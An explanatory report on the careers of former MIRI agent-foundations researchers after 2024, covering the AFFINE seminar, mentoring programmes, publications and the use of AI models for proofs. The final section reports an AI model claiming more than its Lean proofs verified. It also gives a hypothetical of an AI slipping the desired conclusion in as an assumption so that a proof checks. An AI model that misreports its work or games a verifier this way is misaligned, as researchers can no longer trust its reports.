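AFFINE was an attempt to provide the umbrella organisation that the researchers' supporters had wanted in mid-2024, but it did not become a stable home for the researchers. When a reader of MIRI's newsletter complained that there was "still no such new home", the person helping to run AFFINE replied that researchers would probably keep applying for money separately, and hoped that somebody would set up a more structured organisation or join AFFINE and improve it.

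In 2026 the name AFFINE appeared on a month-long seminar for newcomers to alignment. No public account seems to explain how the earlier AFFINE became the seminar. Demski was a research scientist at the first and a mentor at the second. But the seminar's organisers wrote early in 2026 that they had "just started", and a later appeal on Manifund describes Mateusz Bagiński, who designed the programme, as the creator of AFFINE. The seminar looks like a new project that took over an existing name and some of its supporters. Bagiński is also linked to the old team through Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who supervised him in 2024 on a fellowship at PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other fields into AI safety.

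The organisers estimated the seminar's cost at $179,520 in Manifund's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026). A private donor paid for the seminar, and participants attended free. It ran from 28 April to 28 May at a chateau in Hostačov, in the Czech countryside, with thirty participants. So many people applied that AFFINE also opened an online version.

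The organisers did not want the participants to produce research. Good mentors are scarce, so the organisers had participants teach one another. In an app built for the seminar, participants marked the topics they were willing to explain, and anyone interested could book a session. Most participants found it hard to believe that nobody would judge them on their output, according to *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026), the organisers' own account. One participant recalled that halfway through the month the organisers called a compulsory meeting to tell everyone to stop focusing so much on producing something they could show. The participant had never heard of another event doing this and was very impressed.

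On a scale of one to ten, participants gave the seminar an average of 9.1 for whether they would recommend it, 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem, and 8 for its long-term effect on their productivity. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 people they had met there. The ratings are opinions formed soon after an enjoyable month, and the one for long-term productivity is a prediction. Nobody compared the participants with similar people who did not attend. The figure for continuing contact is more informative than the ratings because it describes something the participants did, but it doesn't show that they worked together.

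Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, doubted beforehand that a programme like this would work. His students had avoided hard problems by switching to easier ones, or to studying mathematics, because the path through a textbook is clear. He thought the organisers had no idea which skills a researcher needs or how to teach them. Bagiński replied that the month was for understanding the problem, and that the best participants could learn the skills over the following eleven months. Mayer later became one of the seminar's mentors.

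Those eleven months were to be a fellowship for about ten people, if the organisers could raise more money. A minimal version needed at least another $60,000, and the full plan, including the seminar, cost about $1.6 million. Benson-Tilsen urged donors to fund at least the minimal version, because he thought learning to work on alignment takes years and much of the seminar's benefit might otherwise be lost. The organisers roughly agreed, estimating that the seminar alone would achieve 44 percent of the full plan's value, and the seminar plus the minimal fellowship 70 percent. In mid-2026 they still only hoped to start a fellowship.

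They had scheduled a second seminar for January and were talking to PIBBSS about working together. The hub they hoped for was a long way off, since three of them were still seeking funding to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months. An organisation in this position can introduce researchers to one another and find recruits, but it can't replace the researchers' salaries.

### Dovetail, ILIAD and the mentoring programmes

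Dovetail, Alex Altair's research group, gives its members colleagues. It also shows how newcomers enter the field. Altair has been a fellow at MIRI, a scholar at MATS and a project leader at AI Safety Camp. Alfred Harwood, who has a doctorate in physics from University College London, became interested in agent foundations at AI Safety Camp in January 2024 and later joined Dovetail. SFF did not list Dovetail among its awards in 2025, and it is unclear who funds the group's work.

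Researchers working alone also need a place to publish. ILIAD has given Demski one, and he wrote a paper for each of its first two conferences. He had a draft of the first paper, *Understanding Trust*, in 2024, and his four students at AI Safety Camp helped him improve it the following spring. The conference and the camp gave him much of the help that colleagues in the same office might have given. It is less clear how closely independent referees examined either paper.

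Some of the camp's participants also stayed in the field. Paul Rapoport, one of the two students who became co-authors of the paper, was announced as a mentor for AFFINE's seminar a year later. He also apparently supervised the programmers who built the first working infra-Bayesian agent. Another of the four, Roman Malov, kept in touch, and Demski thanked him in 2026 for conversations about his newer work on trust. Keeping at least two of the four in contact with the subject is a good result for a three-month project, though the numbers are tiny.

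MATS took longer to accept Demski, who applied unsuccessfully to mentor there in 2025 and was accepted for the summer of 2026. He offers each student one or two hours of individual discussion a week. He says a suitable student has both philosophical and mathematical skill, and that someone with a great deal of one and none of the other would struggle. This leaves a small pool of recruits. Lucius Bushnaq, who later mentored at AFFINE's seminar, often has the impression that MATS graduates have not heard even the basic case for thinking alignment might be hard. If he is right, a large training programme can still leave theorists with few people to choose from.

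PIBBSS has supported work closer to Demski's. One of its fellows, Martín Soto, studied how an agent could follow updateless decision theory while still learning mathematics, and worked with Demski on this problem in the summer of 2024. In 2025, SFF recommended just over $1 million for PIBBSS, but all except $20,000 was conditional on PIBBSS raising outside money.

All of these programmes are better at recruiting people than keeping them. A mentee who wants to continue after the summer needs a salary, and the organisations that train theorists mostly can't offer one. The programmes also make Demski a teacher. Students can find mistakes and extend a theorem, but they are less likely than an experienced colleague to tell him he is working on the wrong problem.

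Richard Ngo worried that AFFINE might not even look for people who would do that. He objected to its plan to select "decent team players", because some of the best scientists are not. An organiser replied that they wanted to keep odd geniuses and disagreeable people who care about the truth. They would exclude only people whose overconfidence stops a conversation.

### Ties with universities

Universities could provide stable posts, referees and students, and Kosoy has argued that the field needs university laboratories. So far, the former team has few connections with universities. None of its members seems to hold a university post, though Kosoy, whom MIRI paid as an associate, is affiliated with the Technion's mathematics faculty.

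The paper on factored space models is the clearest case of a collaboration that reached beyond MIRI. Garrabrant and Eisenstat wrote it with four others, and two of the six authors did not list MIRI as an affiliation. Demski's recent work on trust relies on a standard that academic philosophers devised, but he and Anson Berns are adapting it without those philosophers' involvement. A theorist can get ideas from reading a philosopher's paper, but reading it doesn't give him someone who can point out where he has misapplied them.

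People who never belonged to the team might build stronger ties to academia. AFFINE, for example, announced Cole Wyeth, Aram Ebtekar and Elliot Thornley as mentors, but did not name their employers. The organisers left all three out when they later listed the mentors they wanted to thank, so the three may not have taken part. Any university posts they hold would connect academia with the wider field, but would not in themselves give former MIRI staff academic colleagues.

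Students are the more visible link to universities. Dovetail's contributors in 2025 included undergraduates at Harvard and the University of São Paulo and a master's student at Imperial College London. But these students can't hire researchers, and in mid-2026 AFFINE's organisers still listed "networking with academics" among the things they had to work out.

### What former members wrote together

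Former members of the team appear to have published only one joint paper between the end of the team in June 2024 and the launch of Resolution in mid-2026:

| Work | Date | Former team members | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored space models | December 2024 | Garrabrant, Eisenstat | Mayer, Wache, Lang, Dell |
| *Understanding Trust* | March 2025 | Demski | Hsia, Rapoport |
| Condensation | 2025 | Eisenstat | None |
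| *Communication & Trust* | 2025 | Demski | None |
| Trust between logical inductors | 2026, unfinished | Demski | Berns |

They probably did most of the work on the joint paper while at MIRI. The collaborators Demski found after leaving were newcomers. The team's members had mostly built their theories alone before 2024 too, so this is not a sharp change.

A list of authors also doesn't show much of how theorists help each other. Demski's review made Eisenstat's theory of condensation accessible to many more people, and he continued to discuss his own research with Eisenstat. But the only regular meetings with a public record are Demski's: the weekly sessions that grew out of AI Safety Camp, his open office hours, and a weekly conversation with Berns, who first came to the office hours. Former colleagues may have been talking every week in private, but if so, they left little trace of it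 before three of them took jobs at Resolution.

### AI models as colleagues

AI models can now provide some of what a theorist wants from a colleague. Demski's two accounts of using them show how much their help has improved.

In the earlier one, *Recent AI Experiences*, Demski says he used to test language models every few months to see whether they were useful to him yet. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 was the first he found useful. He gave it all his notes on a project and asked questions, and it could remind him of ideas he had recorded and forgotten. When he wrote his second ILIAD paper, he used a program that offers several continuations of a draft and lets the writer choose among them. He turned to it when the next step in the mathematics seemed obvious. When he was stuck, it was useful mostly as something to talk to. He wrote most of the paper himself, though the AI wrote more of the formulas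 than of the prose.

By 2026 the models were doing much more of the mathematics. In *What Comes with Cheap Math* (2026), Demski describes two months of work with Berns on when one logical inductor should trust another. They mostly used Claude Opus 4.8 and occasionally got a second opinion from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. They also sent each other the full transcripts of their conversations with the models, so that each could ask an AI to summarise whatever interested him in the other's work.

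Demski asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, a programming language that checks proofs. He studied the proofs in ordinary mathematical notation, as he would in a paper, but did not read the Lean proofs or even the exact statements of the theorems. Instead, he asked Claude whether those statements matched the claims made in English. These checks exposed several large gaps between what Claude had claimed and what Lean had verified, and he supposes there are more.

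Suppose, for example, that a researcher asks an AI to prove that people can safely follow the advice of any AI that passes a certain test. The AI doing the proof can't find one, so it adds the assumption that an AI that passes the test never gives bad advice. Lean will accept the proof because the conclusion follows from that assumption. The theorem is correct but worthless, because it assumes what the researcher wanted to prove. Lean can't detect this, or check whether any real AI would satisfy the assumption.

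Demski therefore has to check for himself that the Lean theorem matches the written explanation, that the explanation captures the idea he had in mind, and that the idea is true of the world. He compares the backlog to the "technical debt" that programmers build up when they write code in a hurry. He also warns that it has become easier to fool oneself. An impressive mathematical model used to be some evidence that its author had thought carefully, but now anyone can produce one without careful thought.

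He was not confident that the new method was faster than the old one. He was thinking more about intuitions and less about the mathematics, and he didn't know how soon he would have reached similar results alone. But he felt that Claude had passed a "tipping point", after which he could keep making progress. He also expected that Anthropic's newer model, Fable, would have done better.

Kosoy and Vinayak Pathak had an easier time with GPT-6 Astra, which improved the bound in their paper on bandits. The model could do more of their work because they had finished more of the thinking that comes before a proof. They knew what a better result would look like, while Demski was still deciding whether his definitions described anything real.

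AFFINE's organisers expect this difference to persist. They quote Demski's remark about the tipping point and agree that models are becoming very good at technical mathematics. But models are easiest to train on tasks where success is easy to check, and nobody has a quick way to check whether a new concept is the right one. People also find it hard to judge work they could not do themselves. The organisers conclude that progress will depend on people who can find the right questions and state them clearly.

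Demski's experience supports the point about judging, since his own understanding became the slowest part of the project. It supports the forecast less strongly, because he chose the question and the standard of trust himself and so did not test whether Claude could choose better ones. AFFINE's organisers also have an incentive to believe the forecast, since they train people in the skill they expect to remain scarce. For now, though, the models have taken over more of the proving than of the choosing. Demski had to decide for himself which results were worth understanding, and he expected a rough draft in his own words to take at least a couple more weeks.
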